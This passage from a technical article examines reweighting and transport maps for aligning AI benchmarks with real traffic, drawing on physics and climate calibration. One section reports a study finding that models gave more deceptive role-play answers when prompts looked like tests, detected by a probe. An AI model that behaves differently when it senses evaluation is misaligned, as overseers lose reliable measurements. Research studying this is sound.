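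Reygner and Touboul's remedy is to let *k* grow roughly as *n*^(2/(*d*+2)). Ignoring constants, this gives about 100 neighbours for 10,000 test items in two dimensions and about 5 in ten dimensions. An evaluator can also run the model several times on the heavily weighted items and average the results. Averaging reduces the noise in those items' scores, and without noise a single neighbour is again the best choice.

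### Entropic smoothing

Entropic regularisation replaces the sharp boundary between catchment areas with a gradual one. The evaluator adds a penalty, with strength ε, for departing from an equal division of each reference input among all the test items. Vayer and Lasalle derive the solution for any starting weights. With equal ones, each reference input divides its mass in proportion to exp(−cost/ε), so that

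*wᵢ* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ exp(−*c*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)/ε) / Σₖ exp(−*c*(*xₖ*, *yⱼ*)/ε).

A very small ε reproduces the nearest-neighbour weights, and a very large one makes all the weights equal, which undoes the correction.

*Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution* (Rigollet and Weed, 2018) analyses a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much the choice of test item depends on the reference input. This penalty and the previous one lead to the same plan when the weights of both samples are fixed, but they can lead to opposite results when the evaluation weights are free.

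When the transport cost is squared distance, the mutual-information penalty yields the weights that would make the reference sample most probable if every real input were a test item plus Gaussian noise. A stronger penalty corresponds to assuming more noise, and with enough noise, a single test item can account for all the traffic and receive all the weight.

The table applies these rules to the worked example, with distance as the cost.

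| Rule | Weights of items 0, 1, 2, 3 | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Nearest test item | 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Two nearest test items | 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| Penalty towards equal division, ε = 0.5 | 0.21, 0.38, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.59 | 3.7 |
| Very strong mutual-information penalty | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

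Using two neighbours cancels the entire correction here because, with only four test items, the second neighbour is often on the other side of the boundary between right and wrong answers. The mutual-information penalty puts all the weight on item 1, which has the smallest average distance to the reference inputs. An evaluator who strengthened the penalty hoping for steadier weights would end up relying on that single item.

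### When a close match gives an accurate score

Copying a score from the nearest test item is reasonable if similar inputs have similar scores. To make this precise, suppose that the expected score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, a property known as Lipschitz continuity. If the nearest test item is at distance *dⱼ*, copying its score then causes an error of at most *L* × *dⱼ*. Averaging over the reference sample gives

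error in the average score ≤ *L* × (1/*m*) Σⱼ *dⱼ* = *L* × Wasserstein distance.

The bound also holds for any other weights, with the Wasserstein distance that those weights produce. By a theorem called Kantorovich duality, the error is exactly *L* times that distance for some score function with this property. The nearest-neighbour weights therefore minimise the worst possible error for such functions, which makes them the cautious choice for an evaluator who knows nothing about the scores except *L*.

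In the worked example, the recorded scores drop from 1 to 0 between items 1 and 2, so *L* is at least 1. If *L* is exactly 1, the bound on the error is 0.47, too loose to be very useful. The evaluator can tighten it using the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. A copied score of 1 can only be too high, a copied score of 0 can only be too low, and no copied score can be wrong by more than 1. With these limits, the average over the reference sample must lie between 0.56 and 0.83.

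Prompts often break the smoothness assumption. Suppose the broadband company charges a fee only to customers who leave before their contract ends. One customer asks, "Will I pay a fee if I cancel before my contract ends?" Another asks the same question with "after" instead of "before". If an assistant answers yes to both, it scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. If the two embeddings are 0.05 apart, *L* must be at least 1/0.05 = 20. A mean matching distance of 0.1 would then allow an error of 2, but the error can't exceed 1 when scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless. If the two embeddings are identical, no value of *L* is large enough.

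The corrected score can be accurate even when the bound is useless. If the copied scores are too high about as often as they are too low, the errors cancel in the average. The errors do not cancel when real inputs are consistently harder than the nearest test items, as they were within most topics in the Warsaw study.

Xiang and colleagues assume that errors vary smoothly with the embedding, which they call a standard condition. They give empirical support for their assumptions about coverage and dimension, but not for this one. An evaluator can partly test the smoothness assumption by hiding each test item's score in turn and predicting it from the nearest remaining item. Pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive word are a harder test. Neither test can detect a consistent difference in difficulty between test items and real inputs. To detect that, the evaluator needs at least some scored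 traffic.

### Inputs with no test item nearby

Transport weights always exist, but a density ratio does not exist if traffic contains inputs that the evaluation set could never produce. This is why Reygner and Touboul chose the Wasserstein distance. In one of their simulations, the realistic inputs lie on a diagonal line and the made-up ones are scattered over the plane around it. The line has no area, so there is no density ratio to estimate. The distance between the reweighted sample and the realistic one still shrank at the predicted rate as the number of made-up inputs grew, and it was smaller when the made-up inputs clustered more tightly around the line.

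For transport weights, overlap means only that a large enough evaluation set would contain items arbitrarily close to every real input. Without overlap, some error remains however much data the evaluator collects. Reygner and Touboul show that, as the evaluation set grows, the mean matching distance approaches the average distance from traffic to the region where test items can occur. For example, if 10% of traffic is at 6 on a one-dimensional scale and test items never go beyond 3, the mean distance cannot fall below 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

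Density-ratio weights leave out a missing input, which in the worked example would give an average of 7/9, or 0.78, over the other nine inputs. Transport weights fill the gap with the score of item 3, giving 0.7. Neither average measures how the model does on the input at 6. If the other nine copied scores are right, the true average over the reference sample is between 0.7 and 0.8.

Matching distances can reveal such gaps, but evaluators need a way to tell when a distance is too large. Xiang and colleagues divide each target item's distance to the nearest scored item by its distance to the nearest other target item. The target items are prompts paired with a new model's answers, and the scored items have answers from older or different models. The ratio was 0.98 for data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, which suggests good coverage. For RewardBench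 2, a benchmark for models that judge answers, it was between 5.7 and 5.9, and more than 94% of target items had a ratio above 2.

Most of that contrast comes from the denominator, the distance to the nearest other target item, which was 0.16 for RewardBench 2 compared with about 0.88. The numerator, the distance to the nearest scored item, was only about 10% larger for RewardBench 2, at 0.94 to 0.96 compared with about 0.86. The high ratio therefore mainly reflects tight clustering among the RewardBench 2 targets, perhaps because the same answer appears in several comparisons.

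The ratio can also miss a real gap. In the worked example, the input at 6 is 3 units from the nearest test item and 3.1 from the nearest other reference input, so its ratio is just under 1. An unusual request is often far from other requests as well as from the test items. It is safer to sort the reference inputs by matching distance and read the farthest ones. The evaluator can then write test items for them, or report what share of traffic has no adequate match.

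### The effect of dimension

Even with full overlap, a traffic input may be far from the nearest test item when inputs vary in many respects. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) explains why with a counting argument. If each of *n* test items is surrounded by a ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions, the balls have a total volume proportional to *n* × *r*^*d*. To cover most of a distribution that fills a *d*-dimensional region, they need a radius of roughly *n*^(−1/*d*). With a smaller radius, much of the traffic lies outside every ball, and its mass must travel farther than *r* to reach a test item.

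The argument holds for any weights, so no reweighting scheme can shrink the distance to traffic faster than *n*^(−1/*d*). Reygner and Touboul prove that the nearest-neighbour weights achieve this rate when test items occur throughout the region that traffic occupies. At this rate, halving the distance takes 2^*d* times as many test items, which is twice as many in one dimension, eight times as many in three, and about 1,000 times as many in ten.

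*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that a sample approaches the distribution it came from at the same slow rate, so the reference sample has a similar problem representing traffic. But the evaluator needs only an average score, and as Chewi and colleagues point out, the error of an ordinary average shrinks at a rate that does not depend on dimension. This is why the number of reference inputs, *m*, enters Portier and colleagues' formula only as 1/√*m*. A thousand logged conversations chosen at random can therefore be enough, even though it may take far more than a thousand test items to have a close match for each conversation.

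The relevant dimension is the number of directions in which inputs vary, which can be much smaller than the length of the embedding. Xiang and colleagues estimated it by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Their embeddings had 2,048 numbers, but the estimates were between 24 and 29. Even at 24 dimensions, halving the matching distance would take 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many test items. The error in the score may shrink faster than the distance if the score depends on only a few of those directions.

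An evaluator who is still writing the test items can place them to reduce the matching distance. Reygner and Touboul note that the best arrangement is flatter than the traffic distribution, with a density proportional to the traffic density raised to the power *d*/(*d* + 1) when the cost is distance. In one dimension this is a square root, so a region where traffic is 100 times sparser should have 10 times fewer test items per unit of length. In ten dimensions it should have about 66 times fewer per unit of volume, which is much closer to copying traffic.

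## Where transport corrections work: physics and climate simulation

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider compare real collisions with simulated ones to work out what a collision produced. The simulations are good but imperfect, and physicists were correcting them by moving and reweighting simulated values long before anyone proposed using optimal transport. If simulated muon energies are slightly too high or too narrowly spread, for example, physicists shift and stretch the values. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* points out that this correction is the optimal transport map between two bell-shaped distributions.

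The output of a classifier usually has a more irregular distribution. Physicists have tended to divide its range into bins and weight each simulated event by the ratio of real to simulated events in its bin. Pollard and Windischhofer point out that weights cannot fill a bin that has no simulated events, and that they can change the predicted number of events when physicists apply them to a new sample. Bins also become impractical when the correction depends on many variables. For these reasons, they proposed moving the classifier outputs too.

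### Control regions and conditioning

Physicists looking for a rare process fit the correction in a control region, a selection of real events whose origin is already known, and then apply it in the region where the process might appear. Fitting the correction to data from that second region could erase the evidence, because it would force the simulation to agree with data that might contain the process.

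This works only if the simulation makes the same mistakes in both regions. Suppose a shopkeeper tests a scale with brass weights and finds that it reads 1% too high at one kilogram and 5% too high at ten. Corrections based on these tests also work for fruit if the error depends only on the load's weight. The shopkeeper needs a different correction for each weight, because a single average correction would be wrong for a shop that sells mostly melons. If the scale also reads differently when the load is off-centre, the correction has to account for position too.

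Weight and position are the conditioning variables in this example. For a collision, let *x* be the measured quantity that needs correcting, *z* the conditioning variables, and *r* everything else about the event, including the process that produced it. Physicists fit a map *T*(*x*, *z*) in the control region. To use it elsewhere, they assume that

*P*_real(*x* | *z*, *r*) = the distribution of *T*(*x*, *z*) when *x* follows *P*_sim(*x* | *z*, *r*),

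with the same *T* for every *r*. This is a factorisation assumption, because it separates the simulation's errors, which may depend on *z*, from the rest of the physics. It resembles the assumption that an evaluator makes when weighting a benchmark by topic, namely that the chance of a correct answer within each topic is the same in testing and in use.

### Fitting the map

Physicists have samples from the real and simulated distributions but no formula for either. Pollard and Windischhofer fit the map by setting two neural networks against each other. One network computes a function *f* that assigns a number to every location. The gradient of the other network is the map *T*. Both networks train on the same quantity:

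average of *f*(*y*) over real events + average of [*x* · *T*(*x*) − *f*(*T*(*x*))] over simulated events.

Training adjusts *f* to make this quantity small and *T* to make it large. As a result, *f* falls where there are fewer moved events than real ones and rises where there are more, and *T* moves events towards regions where *f* is low. Once the two distributions agree, changing *f* no longer reduces the quantity.

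The term *x* · *T*(*x*) keeps the movement small. The squared distance between *x* and *T*(*x*) is |*x*|² + |*T*(*x*)|² − 2*x* · *T*(*x*). When the moved events follow the real distribution, the averages of the first two terms are fixed, so a larger average *x* · *T*(*x*) means less total movement.

Pollard and Windischhofer tried this on invented data with one variable. The "real" signal was an equal mixture of two bell curves, both centred at 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.25. The simulation produced a single bell curve centred at −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. They then ran a closure test, which checks whether the corrected simulation agrees with the real data. After about half an hour of training on a laptop, the two agreed to within 5% in every bin of a histogram.

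The agreement was equally close when half of the events came from a background process that the simulation already described correctly. The map left those events in place and moved only the signal. When the simulation had an uncertain parameter that changed the position and width of its peak, one conditional map gave agreement to within 10% for each value tested. With a single variable, matching percentiles gives the optimal map without a neural network, so the simplest of these tests mainly confirms that the training finds the right answer.

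### The ATLAS calibration

ATLAS used the method on real collisions to calibrate a classifier of jets, the narrow sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. The classifier gives three probabilities for each jet: that it contains a particle with a bottom quark (a b-jet), one with a charm quark, or neither. Conventional weights for b-jets usually differ from 1 by less than 5%, but physicists must derive them separately for each threshold or set of bins.

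ATLAS selected events from 2015 to 2018 with one electron, one muon and exactly two jets for its control region. Most of these events come from pairs of top quarks, which decay into bottom quarks, so most of the jets are b-jets. ATLAS converted the three probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fitted a map that moves all three together.

The map depends on the jet's momentum across the beam. The average correction to each log-odds value was at most 0.1 for jets with momentum between 30 and 100 GeV, but grew to between 0.5 and 0.75 at the lowest and highest momenta. To see why conditioning on momentum matters, suppose that 90% of the jets in a control region need a correction of 0.1 and the other 10%, at high momentum, need 0.6. Applying the average correction of 0.15 to every jet would leave an error of 0.45 in a search that used only high-momentum jets.

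The simulation also got the distribution of momentum wrong, and a map that moves only classifier outputs cannot correct that error. ATLAS therefore drew momenta from the real data and generated simulated classifier outputs to go with them, which has the same effect as reweighting by momentum. The calibration matches the mix of conditioning variables first and then moves the measured values within that mix.

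The simulated classifier outputs for jets other than b-jets were also inaccurate, so ATLAS first corrected them with a separate map fitted to events containing a Z boson, where such jets are common. In parts of that sample, the simulation predicted more b-jets than the data had jets of any kind, so moving the other jets could not make the two agree. ATLAS assumed that all the real jets in those parts were b-jets. It then counted the whole effect of the correction to the other jets on the b-jet map as an uncertainty.

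The calibration used one map instead of a separate set of weights for each selection. Afterwards, simulation and data agreed within the uncertainties at four standard thresholds, which accept 60%, 70%, 77% and 85% of b-jets. They also agreed for more complicated selections from a search for Higgs bosons decaying to charm quarks. That search first rejects likely b-jets, then sorts the remaining jets by how much they resemble charm jets.

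These selections all depend on the three outputs that ATLAS had fitted, and ATLAS made all the comparisons in the same sample of top-quark events. The comparisons are good evidence that the map reproduces the joint distribution of the outputs, but they don't test the factorisation assumption. Testing it would require b-jets from another process. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* suggests that conditioning on more properties of the jet might help the correction apply to other processes.

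The transport map was about as precise as conventional weights. Random fluctuations in the data affected it less because it varies smoothly with momentum. ATLAS measured those fluctuations by refitting the map 33 times on random resamples of the data. The conventional method had smaller background uncertainties because it estimates the proportions of different jets from the data at the same time as the weights, which the transport method cannot yet do.

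Weights chosen to correct one property also change every property correlated with it, whereas a map changes only the properties it moves and anything computed from them. For instance, if short prompts tend to be about different topics from long ones, giving the short ones more weight also changes the mix of topics, but shortening prompts does not. Which correction is better depends on whether the mix of topics was wrong.

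### A map in 128 dimensions

Algren and colleagues applied the correction at an earlier stage. They trained a neural network that sorts jets into ten classes. The network summarises each jet as 128 numbers, and its later layers compute the class scores from those numbers. If physicists could correct the 128 numbers once, they wouldn't have to separately correct every quantity computed from them.

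The "real" data in this experiment came from a second, altered simulation. The team added 10% to 30% more blurring to the measured distances between particle tracks and the collision point, and doubled two scales in the theoretical calculation. They fitted a map only for ordinary quark and gluon jets, and did not make it depend on momentum. The experiment therefore tests whether a transport map can be fitted in many dimensions, but not whether a map fitted in a control region works for another kind of event.

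The two simulations barely overlapped in the 128-dimensional space. Algren and colleagues concluded that the dilution factor for reweighting was very large and that usable weights might not exist. This is roughly what the Gaussian formula suggests for so many dimensions.

The transport map did much better. The team checked it by training new classifiers to tell moved jets from target jets. The classifiers did no better than guessing on the network's last hidden layer and its ten outputs. The distributions of the individual class scores, and of quantities physicists compute from them, also agreed well. But a classifier could still find a small difference in the space where the team had fitted the map. In their slides, Algren and colleagues attribute this difference to noise or imperfect matching introduced by the map, and note that it did not carry through to the later layers.

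This is encouraging, because an imperfect correction can still be useful if the remaining error does not affect the final result. But the later layers were an easier test, since the two simulations already differed less there before any correction. Those layers were also trained to separate ten particular classes, and a new use of the 128 numbers might depend on the details that still did not match.

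The fit also took far more data than most evaluators have. The team trained on about 8.2 million jets from each simulation, which took around 48 hours on a mid-range graphics processor. They could then easily score the moved jets by feeding each changed set of 128 numbers into the later layers. An evaluator who moves a prompt's embedding usually has no function that turns the new embedding into the tested model's score.

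### Adding a few known answers

Agreement between two distributions cannot show which simulated item corresponds to which real one. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) presents RoPE (robust posterior estimation), a method for inferring a hidden quantity from measurements when the only available simulator is inaccurate. RoPE addresses the matching problem by using a small set of real measurements for which the true value of the hidden quantity is known.

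For example, an engineer might want to infer the speed of a fan from pressure readings in a wind tunnel, using a simulator that leaves out some of the physics. Following the account of RoPE by Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, the engineer would:

1. Train one network to summarise simulated readings and another to estimate the fan's speed from the summaries.
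2. Take a few real readings at known speeds, simulate the same speeds, and adjust a copy of the first network until each real reading has nearly the same summary as its simulated partner.
3. Compute an entropic transport plan between a batch of new real readings and a fresh set of simulated ones.
4. Estimate the speed behind each real reading by combining the estimates for the simulated readings paired with it, weighted by the plan.

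The last two steps are close to copying scores from nearby test items. If the engineer doesn't constrain how much each simulated reading counts, the plan follows the same rule as transport weights with a penalty that favours equal division. The second step uses known answers to decide which readings should count as similar, which transport alone does not do. For an AI evaluator, a small sample of scored traffic would serve as the known answers.

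Wehenkel and colleagues also assume they know the prior, meaning how often each value of the hidden quantity occurs. Suppose half of the simulated readings come from a slow fan and half from a fast one, while 80% of the real readings come from a fast fan. A plan that uses all the simulated readings equally must pair 30% of the real readings with simulated readings from the wrong fan speed. RoPE can relax this requirement, but the engineer has to choose by how much.

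Wehenkel and colleagues found that RoPE gave informative estimates with reliable margins of error on four synthetic tasks and two real ones. Developers of rival methods have reported less favourable results. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports that its own method beat RoPE on a simple Gaussian task. On measurements from a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, the new method outperformed the comparison methods by the most when there were few known answers, and errors fell as that number grew.

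RoPE also needs many new measurements at once. *MA-SBI* (2026) tested it on a standard problem with only 12 real observations and measured how easily a classifier could tell its estimates from the correct ones. A score of 0.5 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible. One version of RoPE scored 0.89 with 12 observations and only slightly better, 0.86, with 200. *MA-SBI* attributes the failure to the coupling step, which averages over simulated runs that resemble the observation but have the wrong underlying values.

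Working in batches also means that the estimate for one measurement can change depending on which others are in its batch. Senouf and colleagues avoid this by removing the constraint on the simulated totals, so each real measurement has its own independent solution. Their version also trains on a large set of real measurements without known answers, and it matched or beat RoPE across their tests.

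### Correcting a climate that has not happened yet

Climate scientists want to correct simulations of the future climate, for which they have no observations. They fit a map from a model's simulation of recent decades to weather records, then apply it to the simulated future. For a single variable, the usual method is to match percentiles, which is optimal transport in one dimension.

Correcting temperature and rainfall separately can leave the relation between them wrong. Robin, Vrac and colleagues (*Multivariate stochastic bias corrections with optimal transport*, 2019) used transport plans to correct several variables together. They tested the method on an artificial chaotic system and on daily temperature and rainfall at 12 places in southern France. In the artificial system, it corrected the correlations between variables almost perfectly, while correcting each variable separately did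 not.

All such methods need some assumption about how the model's errors will behave in a different climate. The simplest is stationarity, meaning that a map fitted to the past remains valid. Suppose a model's past temperatures have a mean of 12°C and a standard deviation of 4, while the observed ones have a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 3. For bell-shaped distributions, the optimal map is

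*T*(*x*) = 10 + (3/4) × (*x* − 12).

If the model predicts a future mean of 16°C, the map changes it to 13°C, which reduces the simulated warming from four degrees to three. This is right if the model exaggerates long-term warming by the same proportion as day-to-day variation. If the exaggerated variation has a separate cause and the simulated warming is accurate, the future mean should be 14°C. The map fits the past perfectly in both cases, so a closure test on past data cannot show which case holds.

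Robin and colleagues also developed a version for a changing climate. It estimates how the model's climate changes between the past and the future, applies a rescaled form of that change to the past observations, and uses the result as the new reference. The correction can then change over time, but its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the change in climate.

In *Should we apply bias correction to global and regional climate model data?*, Ehret and colleagues (2012) question whether corrections of this general kind remain valid as the climate changes. They also argue that forcing simulations to agree with past observations narrows the range of predictions without a good physical reason, which hides uncertainty instead of reducing it. Scientists can partly test whether a correction remains valid by fitting it to the coldest years on record and checking it on the warmest, but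 future years may be warmer than any on record. An evaluator who fits a correction to last month's logs similarly assumes that it will hold for next month's traffic.

### What these fields have to work with

Physicists and climate scientists mostly correct continuous variables. An energy, a log-odds value or a temperature can change slightly and still be a possible measurement. Rainfall is a partial exception, because many days have exactly none. Pollard and Windischhofer's method assumes continuous variables with smooth distributions, though they say it can be extended to discrete ones with more technical work.

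Pollard and Windischhofer note that the discrepancies in collider physics are also usually small. The gap between the climate benchmark and users' climate questions was far larger.

Physicists can also fit the correction in a control region, where they already know what produced the data. The top-quark events give ATLAS a large supply of jets that are mostly b-jets, and RoPE's known answers serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. Climate scientists can use only the past as a control region, which is useful to the extent that the model's errors persist. For an AI evaluator, a control region could be a type of request that is common in traffic and easy to score, such as questions with answers in a database. The correction would carry over to other types of request only if their test items differed from real ones in the same way.

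ATLAS processes simulated and real collisions with the same reconstruction software and the same classifier, so a given output means the same thing in both. In climate science, measurements and simulations are less directly comparable, because a weather station measures conditions at one point while a model computes an average over a large area. A map fitted between the two corrects for this difference in scale as well as for errors in the model. AI evaluators can get closer to the ATLAS setup by computing all embeddings with the same model and recording real prompts with the same kinds of context that the test items include, such as earlier messages and system instructions.

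## How prompts are compared, and whether they can be moved

An evaluator can shift a prompt's embedding as easily as a physicist can raise a simulated jet's energy by 3%, but the result is a list of numbers, and the tested model takes text as input. The evaluator therefore has to turn the shifted embedding back into a prompt, find a way to work without text, or rewrite the original prompt. All three approaches rely on condition 2, that the representation contains everything that affects scores, because the evaluator uses the representation to decide where to move each prompt.

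### From an embedding back to a prompt

The simplest substitute is the real prompt nearest to the shifted embedding. It is realistic but usually has no reference answer, and an evaluator who could grade responses to real prompts would not need a transport map. Using the nearest test item instead reproduces the nearest-neighbour weights.

Another option is to average in embedding space and never recover a text. If a transport plan divides a test item among several real prompts, the evaluator can move its embedding to their weighted average:

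*T*(*xᵢ*) = Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ* *yⱼ* / Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ*,

where *xᵢ* and *yⱼ* now stand for embeddings. Averages are less spread out than the points they come from. If the real prompts are at 0 and 2 and the plan divides every test item equally between them, all the test items move to 1, where there are no real prompts. The moved points also have no scores. The evaluator could train a predictor that estimates scores from embeddings, but could then apply it directly to the reference prompts, so moving the test items would add nothing.

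An embedding can sometimes be decoded into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text, which guesses a text and then revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original embedding. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and allowed up to five revisions. With the most easily decoded of three embedding models, vec2text recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization. It recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, perhaps because many have the same form, and did worst on short pieces of code.

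These were unmoved embeddings of real texts. A moved embedding has no original text to recover, so the evaluator needs a sensible prompt that belongs at the new location. A close match in embedding space doesn't guarantee the right wording. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) tested decoders on embeddings with added noise. One decoder's texts had an embedding similarity of 0.85 to 0.96 with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, but shared almost no phrases with them.

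Better decoders are possible for a narrow subject. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, trained a language model on about 190,000 abstracts of clinical trials and their embeddings. When they gave it points between or near the embeddings of real abstracts, it wrote plausible abstracts for trials that had never taken place. When they moved an embedding in the direction associated with participants' age or sex, the new abstract changed accordingly. An evaluator could train a similar decoder on prompts, but it would not supply the correct answers that test prompts need.

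### Rewriting the prompt

The most practical way to move a prompt is to have a language model rewrite it in the style of real prompts, but a small edit can change the task.

The maths question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 metres. What is its largest possible area?" has the answer 25 square metres, for a square with sides of 5 metres. A rewriter might turn it into "I've got 20 metres of fencing for a rectangular chicken run against the side of my house. How big can I make it?" The house now supplies one side, so the run can be 10 metres long and 5 metres deep, with an area of 50 square metres. An evaluator who kept the old answer key would mark the correct answer of 50 wrong.

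A rewrite can also break a sandbox task. Suppose the sandbox contains a file, orders.csv, and a script that adds up the orders incorrectly. The original prompt asks the agent to repair the script, and an automatic test checks the total. If the rewritten prompt asks the agent to fix "the totals in last month's spreadsheet", the agent may look for a spreadsheet that does not exist. It would then fail because the request no longer fits the environment, and the failure would be weak evidence about its ability to repair scripts.

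The evaluator therefore has to check each rewritten item, run the model on it again and mark the new output.

When Kim and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench problems for RealSWE, they kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged. They used only problems that contained every type of information they wanted to vary, which left 403 of 1,229. A language model then checked the decomposed and rewritten problems against criteria that human annotators had also used, and 22 failed. The remaining 381 were no easier than the excluded problems.

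They chose which information to keep so that the mix of information types matched that of real requests. The final descriptions averaged 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 for real requests. This is modest evidence that the matching worked, since they had matched the type of information and the style rather than the length. The seven models also ranked differently on the rewritten problems, and one rose from fourth to second.

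Removing information from a prompt can also make a reasonable repair fail the original tests. For example, "The server crashes on empty input, fix it" does not specify whether the server should return an empty result or an error message, and the tests may accept only one of these. Some of the 8-point drop that Kim and colleagues found when they left out the desired behaviour could come from such cases.

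Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, changed the conversation around a task while keeping the code repository and final tests fixed. Their data covered 4,782 sessions of software engineers using coding agents in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and the engineers often switched between kinds of request. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent receives one long message per task, and 94% of these messages ask for a bug fix or a new feature.

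SWE-TaskFlow uses a language model to split each problem into three messages. Together, the messages must preserve every requirement and add none, and the agent must be able to act on each message when it arrives. Of 731 problems, 700 passed the checks. The method can also insert questions about the code, each with a reference answer and a script that checks the answer in a clean copy of the repository.

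Slinko and colleagues scored the match to real sessions from 0 to 100, based on session length and the mix and order of request types. The match rose from 59.6 to 77.8 when they chose the number and position of the questions. Splitting the problems roughly doubled the cost of running the agents, but neither change had a consistent effect on how many problems the agents solved. The features that made the conversations more realistic may have had little influence on success, or three runs per condition may have been too few to detect an effect. The method can't yet add requests for planning or code review, because there is no established way to check the responses automatically.

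### Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to guide the rewriting of prompts. They wanted to find out whether models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test, as they might if they can recognize tests (evaluation awareness). Their 371 role-playing prompts each gave the model a character and a situation in which that character might lie.

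The classifier was a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt. Earlier researchers had trained it on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. For each original prompt, Xiong and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven shorter, more conversational versions. They kept the version the probe scored as most like deployment, or the original if no version scored higher.

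The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment-like rose from 14.8% to 26.4% after rewriting. Random changes to the sentences gave 15.1%, so arbitrary rewording alone does not explain the increase. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the style of the rewrites, because the rewrites were chosen by taking the highest of seven scores and the random versions were not. Choosing this way tends to raise the result even if the versions differ only by chance.

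The probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests. To match deployment traffic, the rewritten prompts would need the same distribution of scores as real prompts. The probe would classify some real prompts as tests too, so having 100% of the rewritten prompts classified as deployment would not necessarily have been the right target. Xiong and colleagues raised each prompt's score as far as they could, whereas a transport map would have been fitted to match the score distribution of real prompts.

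Six models then responded to both versions, and other language models labelled each response honest, deceptive or a refusal. On average, deceptive responses fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest responses and refusals each rose by about 13.

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
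| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

*Change after rewriting, in percentage points.*

Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deception when they perceive a test. Their published examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that rewriting the prompts changed the model's task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asks what happened, Claude invents technical problems in character. In the rewritten version, the employee asks the model what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends taking responsibility. The facts of the story are the same, but the model is now giving advice instead of playing a part, and a model can lie in character and still give honest advice.

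The researchers checked by hand that all 371 rewrites preserved the original intent. Larger increases in the probe score went with more frequent shifts away from deception, but the prompts whose scores rose most may also be those whose task changed most. To isolate the effect of looking like a test, an evaluator would have to keep the role-playing instruction and change only the format and wording.

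### The representation decides what counts as a match

To judge whether rewritten or generated prompts resemble real ones, an evaluator has to describe them in some way, and different descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators, language models that play the part of a user, with real users from WildChat. A language model summarised what each user wanted in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulator then pursued the same goals in conversation with an AI assistant.

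Mehri and colleagues had a language model describe how each user behaved, including how fully they specified their requests, how they reacted to answers and how polite they were. The descriptions left out the subject of the conversation. The researchers embedded these descriptions rather than the conversations themselves, grouped them into 500 clusters, and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster.

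They measured the gap by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of cluster shares and *M* is their average, it is

½ Σ *P*(*c*) log[*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) log[*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)],

summed over all clusters *c*. It is zero when the shares are identical. For coding, two groups of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028, while the best simulators had about 0.25. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.41, and the best simulator there had trained on WildChat.

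Embeddings of the raw conversations gave a very different picture for coding.

| Simulator | Coding, raw text | Coding, behaviour | Writing, raw text | Writing, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.042 | 0.427 | 0.345 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.054 | 0.248 | 0.282 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.246 | 0.319 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.149 | 0.608 | 0.414 | 0.660 |

Of the seven closed-source models used to simulate users in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to real coding users by raw text and furthest from them by behaviour. The simulators probably looked realistic by raw text because each was given a real user's goal, so their conversations covered the same subjects as the real ones. The behavioural descriptions showed differences in manner. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, was too friendly and grateful, and it rarely reproduced the terse commands of real users.

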